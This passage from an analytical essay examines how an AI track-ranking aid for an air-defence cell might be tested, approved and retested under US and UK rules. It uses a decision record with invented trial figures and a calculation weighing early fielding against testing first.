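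Supplementary documents fill some of these gaps, but project offices have to find and interpret them. Manual 5000.101 requires criteria for testing after release, but Lugo and Davis did not include it in the list of principal documents they compiled in November 2025. A busy project office might also overlook it. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the buying process for AI. They used invented projects, so their study shows what the documents contain but not how experienced officials work around the gaps.

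Independent testing also needs staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the manual. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from the manual. With fewer staff, it has to review fewer programmes, spend less time on each or rely more on the armed services' own testers. None of these options makes a particular test worse, but each leaves fewer independent people to notice when a test has left something out.

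### A decision record for the cell

An approving authority needs the evidence in a form it can question. Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they conclude that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, because a fielded agent may no longer behave like the one that was tested. They recommend making narrow claims instead of a general claim that a system is safe, making someone responsible for each remaining uncertainty, and setting conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid.

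A decision record for the cell could apply these ideas to each effect on the crew. Suppose 20 crews have completed a simulator trial with up to 20 tracks. The results and limits below are invented.

| Effect | Evidence | Remaining risk | Limit on use | Trigger for a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting wrong rankings | Crews corrected 84 of 120 planted errors | 17 to 43 per cent of errors may get through | Without a completed check, the spoken reports decide | An update that often changes the top three |
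| Volunteering information | Data-link operators volunteered a fifth fewer facts than those in baseline crews | The commander may not hear where an aircraft took off | The data-link operator always reports before the list check | A new data feed, or a plan to remove the operator |
| Workload | The identification officer's score rose from 60 to 75 | Late corrections when many tracks need identities | No more than 20 tracks | A plan to use the list in larger attacks |
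| Noticing a frozen list | All 20 crews noticed within a minute | Up to 14 per cent of crews may miss it | The screen removes a list after ten seconds | A new display or network |
| Working without the AI | Crews succeeded four weeks after their last drill | Unknown after a longer gap | A drill at least every four weeks | A longer interval, or many new crew members |
| Fatigue late in a deployment | None | Unknown | Use only in the first week | A plan to extend use beyond that |

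The last row is needed because test results alone would not show what was left untested. If that row is empty, the authority must either limit the system's use or guess how it will perform.

The authority may not learn much from percentages about what it is accepting. If the top three change 12 times an hour and the AI gets 5 per cent of these lists wrong, a six-hour watch would have 72 lists, with an average of 3.6 wrong. Crews that correct 70 per cent of the wrong lists would miss about one per watch. That might do no harm on a quiet watch, but the authority should know that it is approving a system in which crews miss wrong lists every day.

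It should also know how well the cell performs without the AI. If baseline crews, ranking tracks by voice, make two comparable mistakes per watch, the list is an improvement despite its errors. Under JSP 936, a project that replaces human decision-making with AI may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. But equal numbers of mistakes can have very different consequences. If the old mistakes were mostly delays and the new ones mostly put friendly aircraft at the top of the list, the new system is more dangerous.

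The record then needs to give reasons for expecting the trial results to hold in service. The trial crews were rested, worked in a simulator and knew that somebody was watching. JSP 936 requires project teams to analyse and mitigate differences between the test environment and the final system. The cell's project team could compare how long crews take to check a list in the trial and on live watches. If checks that took eight seconds in the trial take two in service, crews are probably no longer reading the list, and the 70 per cent figure no longer applies.

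The approving authority should accept the remaining risk, rather than the cell's commander, who did not choose the software, cannot change it and has probably not seen the full trial results. The battalion commander should enforce the limits, and the programme manager should guarantee that crews receive the version the trial tested. The cell's commander would still answer for each engagement, within limits that others have justified. All four should sign the record, and each signature should cover a named software version and a crew of five until a stated date when the approval ends.

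### What should trigger a new trial

The American manual lists new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to measure performance again. The British directive requires tests after an update to the AI, checks after substantial changes to the hardware or software it runs on, and a reassessment of how people exercise control when the context of use changes. Neither document lists a smaller or less experienced crew as a trigger. Removing the data-link operator would leave the software unchanged, but it would invalidate the trial's evidence on volunteering information and probably its evidence on checking the list.

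A full trial after every change would make updates almost impossible. The cell could match the size of the test to the size of the change:

- **No effect on rankings or displays,** such as a security correction: rerun the recorded attacks automatically.
- **Different rankings:** if the top three change in more than five of 100 recorded attacks, try those attacks with a few crews.
- **A change to the crew's work,** such as a new procedure, a missing post or an AI that also recommends launchers: repeat the full trial.

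The threshold of five is arbitrary, and the unit should adjust it after seeing how well it predicts changes in crew behaviour. An update that alters only two attacks could still be serious if both involve friendly aircraft, so someone has to review the cases as well as count them.

Evidence can also go out of date when nobody has changed anything. Richard and colleagues note that an AI agent that stores information between sessions gradually becomes a different system from the one that was tested. Even if the cell's ranking software stores nothing, its crew remembers how it has performed. After six months of good lists, the crew may check them less carefully, and the enemy may have learned to fly in ways that receive low scores. An approval that expires after six months would force somebody to review both possibilities. The review need not be another full trial if drills with planted errors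 show that crews still catch about as many as before.

If an approval expires during a war, the unit is unlikely to switch the software off, and a commander who extends the approval without new evidence makes the review a formality. The record should therefore specify in advance who may grant an extension, for how long, and what evidence that person must see.

### Fielding early or testing first

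The cell wanted the AI mainly for large attacks, but the trial provides no evidence about attacks above the limit of 20 tracks. If such an attack comes in a war, the authority may have to choose between a method it knows will fail and an AI that nobody has tested under those conditions.

Supporters of early fielding want armed forces to accept more of the second risk. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and describes a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce that will bring AI to the front line. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing during development and fielding. Supporters can also point out that some evidence, such as how crews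 behave after months of use, can be gathered only once a system is in service.

Both sides can cite the war with Iran. Central Command used Maven to strike targets at a pace that would be hard to sustain with older methods, and it learned in use by tightening its targeting procedures during the war. But it tightened them only after the strike on the school in Minab, and AI's role in that strike remains unresolved. Critics can reasonably say that it would have been better to learn the same lesson in a trial with outdated intelligence records. Such a trial may or may not have exposed the weakness, because its designers would have had to think of it.

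techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for a technology trade association, adds an argument about dependence on suppliers. It treats the ability to verify independently what an AI system does as part of a country's control over it. An armed force that fields software before it can test it has to rely on the supplier's account of how the software behaves.

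A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a battery at war faces ten dangerous tracks a month for a year, and its old method misses 20 per cent of them. With the AI, the battery would miss 10 per cent if the new procedure is good and 30 per cent if it is bad. The authority thinks there is a 70 per cent chance it is good. A three-month trial would reveal whether the procedure is good, and the battery would return to the old method as soon as it knew the procedure was bad.

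| Choice | Expected number of missed tracks in a year |
|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 24.0 |
| Test for three months, then decide | 17.7 |
| Field now and discover a bad procedure after one month | 15.9 |
| Field now and never discover a bad procedure | 19.2 |

With these numbers, early fielding is better than testing first if the unit would discover a bad procedure within about seven months of service. In a heavy war it probably would. After two months and 20 dangerous tracks, a good procedure would have missed about two and a bad one about six, and the unit would know about most of the misses because something would have been hit.

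The case for early fielding is weaker when mistakes are rare, because crews have few chances to learn from them. Patriot crews shot down only two friendly aircraft in the 2003 war, so a battery could work for months without such an accident and without learning how close it had come to one. A week of simulator trials can include a hundred friendly aircraft that look like missiles. Crews learn even less about attacks from peacetime service, although a bad procedure also does less damage when nobody is attacking. The calculation leaves out friendly aircraft, so it makes early fielding look safer than it is.

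It also assumes that the battery can return to the old method at once. That is realistic if the crew still has five people who practise the six old steps, but not if the army has already cut the data-link operator's post because the software seemed to work. Restoring an earlier version of the software takes minutes, but training a new data-link operator takes months. An authority under pressure could therefore give the ranked list a short-term approval for larger attacks, while refusing any change that would be slow to undo, such as cutting that post.
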